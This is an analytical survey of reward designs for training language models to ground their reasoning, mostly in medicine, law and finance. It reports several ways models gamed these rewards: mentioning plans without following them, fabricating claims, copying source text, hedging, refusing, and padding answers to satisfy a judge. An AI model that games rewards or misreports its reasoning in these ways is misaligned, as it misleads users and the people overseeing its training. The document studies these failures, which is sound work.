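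The models learned to earn this reward. After supervised training on worked examples, the 1.7B model mentioned its plan in 31.5% of outputs on the 2024 AIME problems, and after reinforcement learning in 81.9%. Mentions of the restated problem rose from 7.2% to 93.7%. Sun and colleagues also used a larger model, QwQ-32B, to judge whether the reasoning followed the earlier sections. By that measure, 95% of outputs followed the plan before reinforcement learning and 94% afterwards. Mentions of a plan can therefore more than double without the model following it any more closely, and a program that checks only for mentions would record a large improvement. The result does not show that references are useless, because adherence was already so high that it had little room to improve.

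*Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026), on recognizing emotions in video and speech, uses approximate text matching to check that the evidence in one part of the reasoning is consistent with another part. A separate reward term compares the reasoning with annotations of the cues in the recording. This term is necessary because reasoning can be internally consistent and still describe something that never happened.

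Required sections may also help by giving the model a place to disclose what influenced it. To test this kind of causal faithfulness, Sun and colleagues added a line to each problem in which an authoritative professor supplied the correct answer. They then looked at cases where a model was wrong without the hint and right with it. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, their structured 4B model acknowledged the hint in 92.7% of such cases, compared with 63.4% for a model of the same size trained on plain reasoning and rewarded only for correct answers. The structured models also acknowledged the hint more often in every other pairing of model size and benchmark, although the difference was only four points for the 8B model on one set of graduate-level science questions.

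Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the facts section, since a model that has to list everything in the problem will list the hint too. That explanation is plausible, and the result is the best evidence here that layout can change what a model reveals. But the two kinds of model learned from different worked examples before reinforcement learning began, so the examples may explain more of the difference than the reward does. A hint is also unusually easy to list because it appears explicitly in the prompt, unlike a bias that the model picked up in pre-training.

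### Similarity to a reference explanation

A format reward does not measure the content of the reasoning. A reward can take content into account without checking each claim by comparing the whole explanation with one that an expert wrote. The oldest method is to count shared words, as the BLEU and ROUGE scores do. Both scores come from translation and summarization research, and they work poorly as rewards. *Med-U1* (2025) reports that training collapsed when BLEU was the reward for open-ended medical tasks. Counting shared words also penalizes a model for writing "heart attack" where the reference has "myocardial infarction".

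Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, used a small encoder instead. An encoder is a model that turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 as a perfect match. The task was to explain answers to questions from the Italian medical school entrance exam, which covers biology, chemistry, physics, mathematics and logic, and the references were explanations by tutors. The similarity reward was:

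R = 4 × [cos(model's explanation, tutor's explanation) − cos(model's explanation, average explanation)]

The encoder represents all exam explanations in fairly similar ways, so even an explanation of the wrong question would score well on raw similarity. Subtracting the similarity to an average explanation leaves what is specific to this question, and multiplying by 4 spreads the result over roughly 0 to 1. For example, if a model's explanation had a similarity of 0.86 to the tutor's and 0.65 to the average, the reward would be 0.84. Pappone and colleagues added this reward to those for the correct answer, the right tags and a non-empty reasoning section. The encoder has 600 million parameters and scores a text in a single pass, so it needs far less compute than an LLM judge.

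They trained an 8B model with this reward and compared it with versions that replaced the similarity term with ROUGE or an LLM judge's score. Three other language models then chose between pairs of explanations based on logical soundness, clarity, completeness and focus. The model trained with the encoder reward received an Elo rating of 1554, compared with 1507 for the ROUGE version, 1481 for the LLM-judge version and 1467 for the original model. By the usual Elo formula, judges would prefer the encoder-trained explanations to the ROUGE-trained ones about 57% of the time, a modest advantage. Adding ROUGE to the encoder reward lowered the rating slightly. All three rewards led to about 58% accuracy on a set of logic, mathematics and physics questions, compared with 46.5% for the original model.

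The judges picked the explanation they thought better. Pappone and colleagues describe the result as more faithful explanations, but the judges' preferences don't measure faithfulness in any of its three meanings. Every model trained by reinforcement learning received some reward for its explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement would have come from rewarding correct answers alone.

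A similarity reward can detect an explanation that is off topic, too generic, or missing a large part of what the expert covered, but it is probably much worse at catching small errors that matter. The encoder compresses the explanation into one list of numbers, and changing one word in two hundred should change those numbers only slightly. An explanation that says a drug is safe in pregnancy may be almost as close to the reference as one that says it is *not* safe, and one that reports a 38% reduction in risk may be almost as close as one that reports 14%. Pappone and colleagues did not test negated or numerically wrong explanations. They acknowledge that the reward is limited by the quality of the encoder and the references, and that models could game it.

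A similarity reward also penalizes sound explanations that take a different route from the tutor's, because they resemble the reference less. Like any reward computed from the text alone, it does not measure whether the model's answer depended on the reasoning it wrote.

Finer comparisons such as BERTScore address part of this problem. BERTScore, which *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) describes in detail, compares texts token by token. An encoder gives each token an embedding that depends on its context, and tokens in the two texts are matched by cosine similarity. The score combines precision (how much of the model's text has a counterpart in the reference) with recall (how much of the reference has a counterpart in the model's text). In medicine, developers have mostly applied it to short answers. *Improving Medical Reasoning with Curriculum-Aware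 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines it with BLEU and ROUGE for reference answers that average about five tokens. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) does much the same with an encoder trained on biomedical text, because correct short answers often share no words with the reference. In both papers, BERTScore helps grade only the answer, not the explanation.

*Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026) applies embeddings to the reasoning itself, for questions about medical images. It embeds each sentence separately and compares the sequence with a reference chain by dynamic time warping, which aligns two sequences in order but lets several items in one match a single item in the other. Two sentences on the X-ray can therefore match one sentence in the reference, but a model that names the diagnosis before describing the image will score worse. Adding this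 reward improved accuracy and semantic quality on all six benchmarks tested. However, the reference chains came from a search algorithm rather than physicians, so the reward favors repeating any wrong steps in them.

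## Rewards that check each claim against its evidence

A reward has to compare each claim with the passage that should support it to catch a wrong figure that a similarity reward would miss. Developers usually do this with an entailment model, which estimates the probability that the passage supports the claim and is small enough to run many thousands of times during training. These rewards measure whether claims are grounded in the passages, not whether the claims are true or whether the stated reasoning actually led to the model's answer.

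Chen and colleagues built a reward that checks each claim against its evidence for the full version of MedAgent-R1, the medical search agent whose fabrication rate nearly doubled under an outcome-only reward.

### How MedAgent-R1 scores an evidence summary

A program first splits the evidence summary into sentences and treats each one as a claim. It then reads the claim's citation markers, which point to numbered search results. The entailment model is a version of DeBERTa-v3-large that Chen and colleagues trained on general, medical and scientific sentence pairs. It scores the claim against each result the claim cites, and the claim keeps the highest score:

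faith(c) = highest entailment probability among the results that claim c cites

A claim without a citation scores 0, even if it is true. The faithfulness reward for the whole summary is then:

r = the average of the claims' scores, if every claim scores above 0.7

r = −0.5 otherwise

An empty summary also gets −0.5.

The 0.7 minimum applies to each claim because well-supported claims could otherwise make up for a fabricated one. If four claims score 0.95 and an invented figure scores 0.10, the average is 0.78. This summary would pass a 0.7 threshold on the average, and adding more easily supported claims could offset further inventions. Under the per-claim rule, the summary gets −0.5. The average affects the reward only once every claim has passed, so that improving a claim from 0.75 to 0.95 still raises the reward.

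This strictness makes the entailment model's mistakes matter more. Suppose it wrongly rejects 5% of sound claims. A summary with two sound claims would then fail about 10% of the time, and one with six would fail about 26% of the time, so the rule favors short summaries. On 200 labeled pairs, 87.5% of the claims the model flagged as unsupported really were, and it caught 84.2% of all unsupported claims. These figures are probably a little too high, because Chen and colleagues chose the 0.7 threshold using the same pairs. They also report the same two percentages for a different task, matching claims to the physicians' lists, which may be a copying error.

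Because only the highest single score counts, a claim that combines a guideline with a trial result can cite both but passes only if one of them supports the whole claim. The entailment model also accepts no more than 512 tokens of evidence. A single guideline passage can be that long, and one search can return five passages, so it is unclear how much of a search result the model checks.

### Searching too little or too much

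The agent chooses its own searches, so it could manipulate the evidence as well as the claims. Skipping the search wouldn't help, because it would have no results to cite and would get −0.5. Chen and colleagues added two signals to block less obvious evasions.

A relevance reward discourages careless searches made only to have something to cite. It is the share of searches that return at least one passage whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the query. Because the reward compares passages with the query rather than the patient's case, a precise search on the wrong topic would still earn the full reward.

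A penalty for extra searches discourages over-citation. Since each claim keeps its highest score, a model could run many searches and attach every result to every claim in the hope that one of them passes. The penalty rises with the number of searches, up to a limit of eight. The total reward is:

R = accuracy + 0.2 × relevance + 0.5 × faithfulness − 0.1 × (searches / 8)

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer, but a gate sets it to 0 if the faithfulness reward is negative.

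The penalty for each extra search is only 0.0125, which is a weak deterrent. Removing the penalty raised the fabrication rate from 4.7% to 5.8%. Removing the relevance reward raised the rate to 6.5% and lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 73.4%.

### The diabetes case under this reward

In the diabetes case, the outcome-only model named the right drugs but left two of its three claims uncited. In one of those two, it reported a 38% fall in all major events, when 38% was the fall in cardiovascular deaths and all major events fell by 14%.

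Under the full reward, the two uncited claims score 0, so the faithfulness reward is −0.5 and the correct answer adds nothing to the reward. If the model's one search counts as relevant, the total reward is 0.2 − 0.25 − 0.0125, or about −0.06.

The model trained with the full reward ran three searches on the same case and found the guideline, the trial report and the official prescribing information on kidney function. The trial report gave the 14% and 38% figures separately, and the model correctly matched 38% to cardiovascular deaths. It cited a search result for each of its three claims. If each claim scored 0.9 and all three searches counted as relevant, the total would be 1 + 0.2 + 0.45 − 0.0375, or about 1.61.

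A single doubtful judgment could still remove most of that reward. The third claim is that the prescribing information raises no concern at the patient's kidney function reading of 72. To recognize that the source supports this, the entailment model has to compare 72 with the source's cutoff of 30. If it scored this one claim at 0.6, the total would fall from 1.61 to −0.09.

The better summary also has a gap that the reward cannot detect. It gives the 38% fall in deaths but leaves out the 14% fall in major events, although the report the model had found included both. Every sentence has support, but a physician who read only the summary would see only the more impressive figure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an entailment model can miss misleading emphasis and omitted caveats. The reward also covers only the evidence summary, so it would not penalize an unsupported figure in the final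 answer section.

The error would be harder to detect if the model cited the trial report but still attached 38% to the wrong outcome. The entailment model would then have to detect that a percentage from the cited passage belongs to a different part of the sentence. Its overall precision and recall do not measure how often it can detect this kind of error.

### Results against the outcome-only model

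Chen and colleagues ran the comparison at two model sizes.

| Model and training | Accuracy (%) | Fabrication rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, supervised only | 69.6 | 16.5 |
| 7B, outcome-only reward | 74.6 | 31.8 |
| 7B, full reward | 75.1 | 4.7 |
| 14B, supervised only | 73.5 | 15.2 |
| 14B, outcome-only reward | 77.8 | 30.5 |
| 14B, full reward | 78.4 | 4.3 |

The half-point gain in accuracy at 7B is about as large as the variation between training runs, so the full reward probably did not change accuracy. The fall in fabrication is far too large to be noise. GPT-5.5 did the final scoring, so the fall is also unlikely to come from the model learning the entailment model's quirks. A second judge, Gemini-3.1 Pro, found that the fabrication rate at 7B fell from 32.5% to 5.2%. GPT-4o, a much stronger model that answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, had a fabrication rate of 8.8% with the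 same search tools.

The full reward also seemed to make advice safer. On 1,000 patient consultations from HealthBench, a benchmark of open-ended health conversations, GPT-5.5 gave the outcome-only model a safety score of 51.3 out of 100 and the full-reward model 64.5. Their accuracy scores were almost the same, at 65.8 and 66.5.

At a fabrication rate of 4.7% per claim, about 13% of three-claim summaries will contain at least one fabricated claim if errors are independent. The entailment model runs only during training, so nothing flags these claims when a physician uses the system.

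When Chen and colleagues removed the faithfulness reward and the gate but kept the two search signals, the fabrication rate was 28.5%, while accuracy was almost unchanged at 74.8%. The search signals therefore do little to reduce fabrication without a check on the claims. Fabrication also depended on the supervised stage, in which they normally leave the retrieved text out of what the model learns to predict, so that it learns to search and does not memorize the passages. When they included that text, the final fabrication rate was 9.2%.

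The method does not seem to depend on one particular entailment model. Chen and colleagues repeated the training with a general-purpose DeBERTa and with BioLinkBERT, a model built for biomedical text. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 points. Overlap with the physicians' lists of expected claims was 79.5 with the general-purpose DeBERTa and 80.8 with BioLinkBERT, compared with 82.6 with the medical DeBERTa and 58.7 for the outcome-only model. Chen and colleagues do not give fabrication rates for these two versions, so the evidence that their grounding was equally good is indirect.

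All of these results come from one recent preprint, and Chen and colleagues built the grounding test themselves.

### Checks for hedging, copying and contrived queries

Chen and colleagues looked for three ways a model could satisfy an entailment model without reasoning any better: writing claims too vague to be wrong, copying sentences from its sources, and putting its expected answer into its search queries so that the results appear to confirm it.

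The queries showed little sign of being contrived. The average similarity between query and answer was 0.41 for the full model and 0.38 for the supervised model.

To detect hedging, they counted specific medical terms and found 2.3 per sentence in the full model's output and 2.1 in the outcome-only model's. This is a weak test, because "empagliflozin may help some patients with diabetes" contains as many medical terms as a precise claim about its benefit. When they doubled the weight on faithfulness from 0.5 to 1.0, they did see hedging, and accuracy fell from 75.1% to 74.1%. So the faithfulness reward does create an incentive to hedge, but the chosen weight of 0.5 seems to limit its effect.

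The evidence on copying is less reassuring. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order, rose from 0.26 in the outcome-only model to 0.34 in the full model. Chen and colleagues consider this modest, and they found that 78% of the 50 outputs they read combined several passages. But if they compared single sentences with whole passages, even a copied sentence could score well below 1 under some versions of the measure.

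Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show how strong the incentive to copy can be. They trained models to write long answers from retrieved passages, and the only reward was the share of sentences that the passages support. A copied sentence nearly always has support. In a set of answers that people had labeled, 12.2% of the sentences that models had written themselves lacked support, compared with 1.9% of the copied ones. If s is the support rate for a model's own sentences, k the rate for copied sentences, and ρ the share of sentences it copies, the reward is:

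R = s + ρ(k − s)

Because k is larger than s, the model can raise its reward by copying more, even if its own sentences get no more reliable. The table shows what happened to Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. "Empty sentences" are sentences the checker accepts based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. "Correct answers" is the exact-match score against the reference answers.

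| Training | Copied text (%) | Words per answer | Empty sentences (%) | Refusals (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 73.5 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Support reward alone | 72.8 | 13.7 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With KL penalty | 39.2 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| With copying penalty | 11.8 | 36.9 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

The support reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 out of 100 while the answers became much less useful. Keeping the model closer to the original stopped the extra copying but led to more refusals. When copying was penalized directly, the model declined to answer most questions.

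MedAgent-R1 has the same weakness, since one copied sentence with the right citation could earn the full faithfulness reward. However, the model did not resort to writing one copied sentence per question, which could hardly have increased its overlap with the physicians' lists to 82.6. The reward for correct answers and the supervised examples may have helped, but neither explains why the model kept writing full summaries. Copying may still have increased moderately.

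Pham, Vu and colleagues propose a method that gives credit only for sentences that pass three tests. Less than half of the sentence's words may come from verbatim runs of five or more words in the passages. The checker must not accept the sentence from the question alone. And the passages must support it with a probability p above 0.5, in which case the credit is:

credit = 1 − ln(p) / ln(0.5)

A sentence with p = 0.6 earns 0.26 and one with p = 0.9 earns 0.85. The method also gives each sentence its own advantage by comparing it with every other sentence in the group of sampled answers. A sentence that fails any test therefore gets the lowest advantage in the group, even if the rest of its answer is good.

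Across 20 combinations of model and question set, the median result was 38% fewer errors among the model's own sentences and 46% more supported ones. Human annotators also found that the share of unsupported sentences from one 8B model fell from 33.2% before training to 24.8% after. One limitation is that the method counts a close paraphrase as the model's own writing. Another is that the trained models refuse less often even when the passages do not contain the answer, which could be dangerous in medicine.

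### Grounding rewards for general search agents

*Beyond Correctness* describes VERITAS, which adds a grounding reward to the training of Search-R1, the general-knowledge search agent. After each search, a 14B judge trained to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores how properly the agent's thinking uses the retrieved text. It scores the thinking as a whole rather than claim by claim. The agent's reward is 1 for a correct answer plus 0.05 times the judge's score. An optional third term, with a weight of 0.02, rewards the agent when the answer appears in its last piece of thinking.

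With the judge's reward, the average grounding score over seven sets of questions rose from 0.608 to 0.697, and the share of correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. Three repeat runs gave accuracies between 44.2% and 44.6%, so the small gain in accuracy seems real. The grounding gain is harder to trust, because the same judge supplied both the reward and the test scores. In a check of 100 examples, the judge agreed with a human reader 91% of the time, but that was before the agent had been trained on the judge's reward.

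The timing of the grounding reward affected the results. In the main experiment, the researchers rewarded only correct answers for one epoch (a full pass through the training questions), then gradually introduced the grounding reward. When they applied it from the start, the grounding score reached 0.766 but only 43.3% of answers were correct. They think an early grounding reward keeps the agent from exploring other ways to solve a problem.

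The same experiments included a version of Search-R1 with a format reward. It was slightly more accurate (43.6%) than the ordinary version, but its grounding score was only 0.363. Its output often went straight from one set of search results to the next query, with no discussion of the results.

A grounding reward can also reduce accuracy. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), training with rewards for grounding and citations generally helped, but one 4B model's score for correct answers on ASQA fell from 62.5 to 51.3. MedAgent-R1's unchanged accuracy may therefore not hold for other models and tasks.

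### Citation rewards in law and finance

Chen and colleagues suggest that their reward would also work for legal arguments that cite statutes and for financial forecasts that cite company filings. It would need a fixed citation format and an entailment model that can handle the subject. They have not tested it in either field.

Most citation rewards in law use a simpler check. Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025), in *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, trained 7B models to answer questions from retrieved sections of Thai law. A model earned up to 1 point for the right format, 0.5 if the sections it cited were among those retrieved, and up to 1 for how well its citations matched the answer key. A separate reward scored the answer's quality. None of these rewards checks whether a cited section supports the sentence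 that relies on it.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues also trained one model with the citation reward alone. On questions of commercial law, its citation score rose from 0.43 to 0.67, but its answers covered slightly less of the reference answer than before training (0.55, down from 0.56) and contradicted it slightly more often. Learning which sections to cite therefore did not teach the model to use them. Adding a reward for similarity to the reference answer raised coverage to 0.72 and the citation score to 0.70. On tax rulings, which were not in the training data, the citation-only model cited less accurately than the untrained one. The researchers did not train a model on answer quality alone, so the experiment cannot show whether answer-based training damages legal citations as it did medical ones.

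Other legal rewards check whether a citation is real. *Better Call Reward* (2026) examines a reward based on surface features such as citation count and text length. Under that reward, a model could earn as much by never committing to an answer as by giving the correct one. The paper recommends adding a term for correctness and counting only citations that appear in a case-law database. A database lookup would catch invented cases, but a model could still cite a real case for something the court never held.

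Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use six temporary rewards in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*. One checks whether statutes are authentic, and another checks whether they are consistent with the conclusion. Only one reward is active at a time, and the algorithm drops it when the model's score on a set of development questions stops improving. This limits the time a model has to exploit a flawed reward, but the algorithm would also drop a check that made the reasoning better grounded without raising the development score.

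*Unilaw-R1* (2025) uses a language model to assess the legal validity of the whole output, including whether it moves properly from rule to facts to conclusion and follows citation standards. This can catch faults that a database lookup would miss, but one overall assessment, like an average, can hide a single bad claim. *LexReward* (2026) notes that existing legal rewards often cover only some aspects of quality, such as whether the predicted judgment is correct.

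No legal or financial study seems to have compared a claim-level citation reward with an outcome-only reward on the same model. In finance, *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (2026) comes closest. Its reward for good advice includes explicit safety constraints. It tests the advice with a judge's rubric and an estimate of the advice's effect on gross profit, and these two measures rank the competing models differently. Neither measure shows whether a claim about a company follows from the filing it cites.

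## Rewards that judge each reasoning step

Checking citations covers what a model writes in its evidence summary, but not the steps that led to it. The model may have searched for the wrong thing, or found a treatment guideline for adults and applied it to a child. A process reward scores intermediate steps like these. To use one, a developer needs a way to score a step and a way to apply that score to the step that earned it, so that training doesn't penalize a good search when the conclusion is bad.

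### How a learned model scores a step

Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) trained a typical step scorer for medicine in *Med-PRM*. The scorer, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, takes as input a question, retrieved medical documents and a chain of reasoning with a marker after each step. At each marker it predicts a plus sign for a correct step or a minus sign for an incorrect one. The probability of the plus sign is the step's score, and the lowest step score is the score of the whole chain. These scores measure factual accuracy and sound logic, not causal faithfulness.

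Labels for training the scorer are hard to get because having experts mark every step costs too much. A common shortcut, borrowed from mathematics, is to have a model continue from a given step several times and check how often it reaches the right answer. A "soft" label is the share of continuations that succeed, and a "hard" label is 1 if any of them does. Yun and colleagues object that this method undervalues sound early steps on difficult questions, where a model may reason correctly at first and still not reach the right answer. The opposite error is also likely on multiple-choice exams. If eight continuations from a worthless step each guess among four options, there is about a 90% chance that at least one is right and the step gets a hard label of 1.

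Yun and colleagues instead gave a larger language model the correct answer and passages from guidelines, textbooks and research literature, and had it label each step. They report that these labels agree better with physicians' labels than labels from continuations do. A model given the correct answer may still rate steps that lead to it too highly.

They used the scorer to choose among up to 64 outputs per question and to select examples for supervised training. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 73.5%, compared with 71.1% for MedS3, an earlier medical system whose scorer learned from continuations. Sohn, Sternal and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Agents for Steering Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning*, criticize this approach because it scores reasoning only after it is finished, when an early mistake has already spread. Their scorer looks up evidence and judges each step as the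 model writes it, and the system drops the weaker partial attempts. With this method, a 4B model answered 81.9% of MedQA questions correctly. The same model got 76.7% when its prompt included retrieved documents and its final answer was the most common one from 64 attempts.

In both cases, the scorer mainly picks out a model's better outputs. Reinforcement learning is a harder test of the scorer because the model can learn to exploit its mistakes.

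### The FaithMed criteria

*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses step scores as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model answers medical questions by searching textbooks, guidelines and research abstracts. Each step is some reasoning followed by a search or a final answer. The scores follow the five stages of evidence-based medicine, which bases clinical decisions on the best available research.

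| Stage | Steps scored | What the criteria ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The first step | A specific clinical question, and the patient features that decide it |
| Acquire | Every search | A named gap in knowledge, and a query that targets it and keeps key details such as the patient's age |
| Appraise | Steps taken after a search returns results | Accurate use of cited passages, and a note of any conflicts or gaps in them |
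| Apply | Steps taken after a search returns results | A check that the evidence fits this patient, and citations for rejecting other options |
| Assess | The final answer | Stated uncertainty, correction of a tempting wrong idea, and a relevant trade-off |

Each stage has three criteria. An LLM judge, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, marks each applicable criterion as met or unmet. The criteria cover grounding and parts of completeness, which also has separate rewards based on coverage. Only one criterion requires the judge to compare claims directly with passages, and it applies only to claims with a citation.

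Zhang and colleagues began with 26 criteria written with clinicians. They had a judge apply these to 300 chains of reasoning by a larger model and then revised the list by fixed rules:

- If the scores of two criteria had a correlation above 0.70 in either direction, a language model merged them.
- If a criterion didn't apply to more than 80% of cases, a language model rewrote it.
- If a criterion was met more than 95% of the time or less than 5% of the time, they removed it.

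After three rounds, 15 criteria remained, and a medical expert made the final edits. The removal rule makes sense for training, since a criterion that every attempt meets can't separate good attempts from bad ones. But the statistics came from the larger model, and a 1.7B model might often fail a criterion that a much stronger model nearly always meets. A rarely met criterion could also be the one that matters most for safety.

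One surviving criterion, the self-check under Assess, could teach the model to misreport its thinking. It requires the model to name a plausible wrong hypothesis, say what counts against it, and switch to a better one. A model that goes straight to the right diagnosis fails unless it makes up a false start, which would raise its score but reduce causal faithfulness.

### Giving credit to the right step

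In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, a 12-year-old has leprosy with four skin patches. According to the retrieved passages, the dividing line between the milder and more severe forms is at six patches, and the milder form is treated with two drugs. The trained model applied this rule and chose the two-drug treatment, while the untrained model chose the three-drug treatment for adults with the more severe form.

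Suppose two attempts make the same good search and find these passages, but only one applies them correctly. If the reward is a single process score for the whole attempt, which Zhang and colleagues call episode-level scoring, the search in the failed attempt loses credit because of a later mistake. This score is especially noisy for early searches, which control only a few of the criteria in the total.

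FaithMed compares each step only with others taken in a similar situation. The first steps of all eight attempts at a question form one group. Later steps form a group if the search results that the model had just read are at least 80% similar as text. Within each group, the algorithm subtracts the average score on each criterion, combines the results into one score per step, and computes an advantage as GRPO does. The total for step k of attempt i is:

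Aᵢₖ = outcome advantage of attempt i + 0.05 × process advantage of step k

Suppose four attempts open with searches that meet 5, 3, 3 and 1 of the criteria that apply. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the process advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If two of the four answers are correct, the outcome advantages are +1 for the correct attempts and −1 for the others. The best search then gets a total advantage of 1.07 if its attempt ended correctly and −0.93 if it didn't, so the process score changes the total slightly but not its sign. If all four answers are correct, the outcome advantages are zero and the process score alone determines which searches training reinforces.

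Under this grouping, a step that follows search results unlike any other attempt's is in a group by itself, so its process advantage is zero. The model therefore gets no process feedback on how it handles evidence that only one attempt found. The judge also scores a search before the results come back, so the Acquire criteria reward a well-worded query even if it finds nothing useful.

*Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) uses a simpler method that rewards the model only after it has finished. A judge scores how well the model gathered information, whether its treatment matches the oncologist's, and whether it linked the evidence to its recommendation. If a thorough workup is followed by a bad recommendation, the workup steps therefore get the same credit as the recommendation.

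### Accuracy with step-level rewards

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of two sizes with FaithMed and compared them with the same models trained by GRPO and rewarded only for correct answers. Each cell gives accuracy with the outcome-only reward, then with FaithMed. Training included questions from the first four benchmarks but not the other three.

| Benchmark | 1.7B (%) | 4B (%) |
|---|---|---|
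| MedQA | 50.9 → 61.4 | 71.3 → 74.8 |
| MedMCQA | 50.1 → 56.9 | 63.2 → 64.1 |
| HeadQA | 68.5 → 75.6 | 84.4 → 85.7 |
| MedCalc-Bench | 27.1 → 33.2 | 39.0 → 56.5 |
| MedBullets | 31.0 → 38.5 | 49.8 → 55.6 |
| MMLU-Pro-Health | 48.1 → 52.0 | 66.1 → 63.5 |
| MedXpertQA | 11.5 → 17.1 | 22.0 → 28.2 |
| Average | 41.0 → 47.8 | 56.5 → 61.2 |

The average gain over the two sizes is about 5.8 points, as Zhang and colleagues state in their abstract. In their introduction they give 10.8, which these results don't support.

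The 1.7B model improved on every benchmark, by 3.9 to 10.5 points. The 4B model's gain was much less even, with more than half of it coming from MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations. Without that benchmark, the average gain would be about 2.5 points. On MMLU-Pro-Health, the 4B model did worse than with the outcome-only reward.

The advantage over outcome-only training was also smaller when the models were first trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 (a cold start). The table gives average accuracy for each combination.

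| Reward | 1.7B, no cold start | 1.7B, cold start | 4B, no cold start | 4B, cold start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 38.6 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 54.2 |
| Outcome only | 41.0 | 46.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 |
| Outcome + episode-level process score | 41.5 | 43.8 | 56.8 | 57.1 |
| Outcome + step-level process score | 47.8 | 47.1 | 61.2 | 59.5 |

Without a cold start, the episode-level score added less than a point to outcome-only training. After a cold start, it lowered accuracy by 2.2 points at 1.7B and 0.3 at 4B. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to misplaced credit. As evidence, they tested a version that compared steps in similar situations but still gave each step the score of the whole attempt. This version improved results only a little, so grouping similar steps is not enough by itself. The explanation is convincing, but they state the weight of the process score only for the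 step-level version, and a different weight might have helped the episode-level one.

Another team's comparison is less favorable to FaithMed. In *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with several published rewards and tested it on MedGUIDE, a set of cancer cases based on clinical guidelines. FaithMed reached a weighted accuracy of 77.8, below the 80.1 from supervised training on answers followed by rewarding answers alone. It followed the guidelines much better, scoring 66.9 compared with 54.5. The format-based CRPO reward scored higher still on following guidelines, at 70.4, but was less accurate, at 75.3. The test may have put FaithMed at a disadvantage, because most of FaithMed's criteria concern searches and their results, while Bhatt and Zitnik built their method for models that work from the patient case alone. Still,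 the results suggest that FaithMed's accuracy gains may not carry over to other settings.

### The judge that gave the reward also gave the test scores

Zhang and colleagues also report large improvements in the reasoning itself. The trained 4B model scored an average of 15.5 points higher out of 100 than the untrained model with the same search tool. Its score rose from 30.2 to 53.9 for Acquire, from 26.1 to 48.5 for Appraise, from 23.3 to 41.4 for Apply and from 9.0 to 19.1 for Assess. The score for Ask was already high and rose from 87.0 to 90.4. Zhang and colleagues give no process scores for the model trained only on outcome rewards, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the process reward.

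The larger problem is that the training reward and these scores use the same 15 criteria and the same judge. Zhang and colleagues don't say this outright, but they separately list the scores Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave for the five stages, and these match the results reported for the 4B model. Training would raise these scores even if the model had only learned which phrases the judge accepts. For instance, the model would meet the trade-off criterion by mentioning one relevant benefit and one harm.

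Dropping one stage from the 1.7B model's reward lowered that stage's score by 8 to 9 points for every stage except Ask, which fell by 3.2. The model therefore learned mostly what the reward covered, but dropping Acquire also lowered the Appraise score by 5.9 points, as one would expect if worse searches leave less to appraise.

A second judge, Gemini-3-Flash, gave nearly the same average score, 51 compared with 50. The two judges agreed on 80% of individual judgments, but their agreement beyond chance was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed least on Acquire. The overall agreement shows that the scores don't depend entirely on one judge. But the second judge comes from the same company and used the same criteria, and its scores can't confirm the size of the gain without scores for the untrained model. Zhang and colleagues accept that a model may learn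 to satisfy the criteria and still make unsupported claims.

### The GRACE step scorer

Pham and colleagues trained a scorer to judge only grounding. Their paper, *GRACE*, also includes the outcome-only experiment that showed a clear loss of faithfulness in the smallest model. For the scorer, they collected about 160,000 chains of reasoning from ten models, each working from passages in the prompt. Three language models then judged whether each step was faithful to those passages and labeled each unfaithful step with one of eight error types, such as contradicting a passage or reversing a condition.

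The three judges agreed on whether a step was faithful 79.2% of the time. Pham and colleagues took their training labels from chains with high agreement, and balanced the set so that half of its 6,915 chains were entirely faithful. People labeled a separate test set, chosen from chains on which the judges disagreed. On that test, a 4B model trained on the judges' labels scored 68.6 out of 100 at classifying steps as faithful or unfaithful. The same training raised an 8B model's score from 49.6 to 71.2.

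A step counts as unfaithful if no passage mentions what it states, even when the statement is true. In one example, a model has to name the main airport in a football team's home city, and its reasoning includes the statement that Bromma is a district of Stockholm. This is true and the final answer is right, but the step is unfaithful because the fact isn't in the passages. A medical version of this reward would penalize a model for using ordinary medical knowledge missing from its sources.

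Pham and colleagues used a 4B scorer to judge each reasoning step during GRPO training. The reward was the answer's F1 score plus the share of steps the scorer judged faithful, with a penalty for bad formatting. Each cell gives the result with F1 alone, then with the step scorer added.

| Model size | F1, logic questions | F1, multi-document questions | Faithfulness, Qwen judge | Faithfulness, Gemma judge |
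|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 53.5 → 56.0 | 39.1 → 40.1 | 63.6 → 74.6 | 64.8 → 74.1 |
| 4B | 70.2 → 72.3 | 53.8 → 55.2 | 77.7 → 78.7 | 75.6 → 76.2 |
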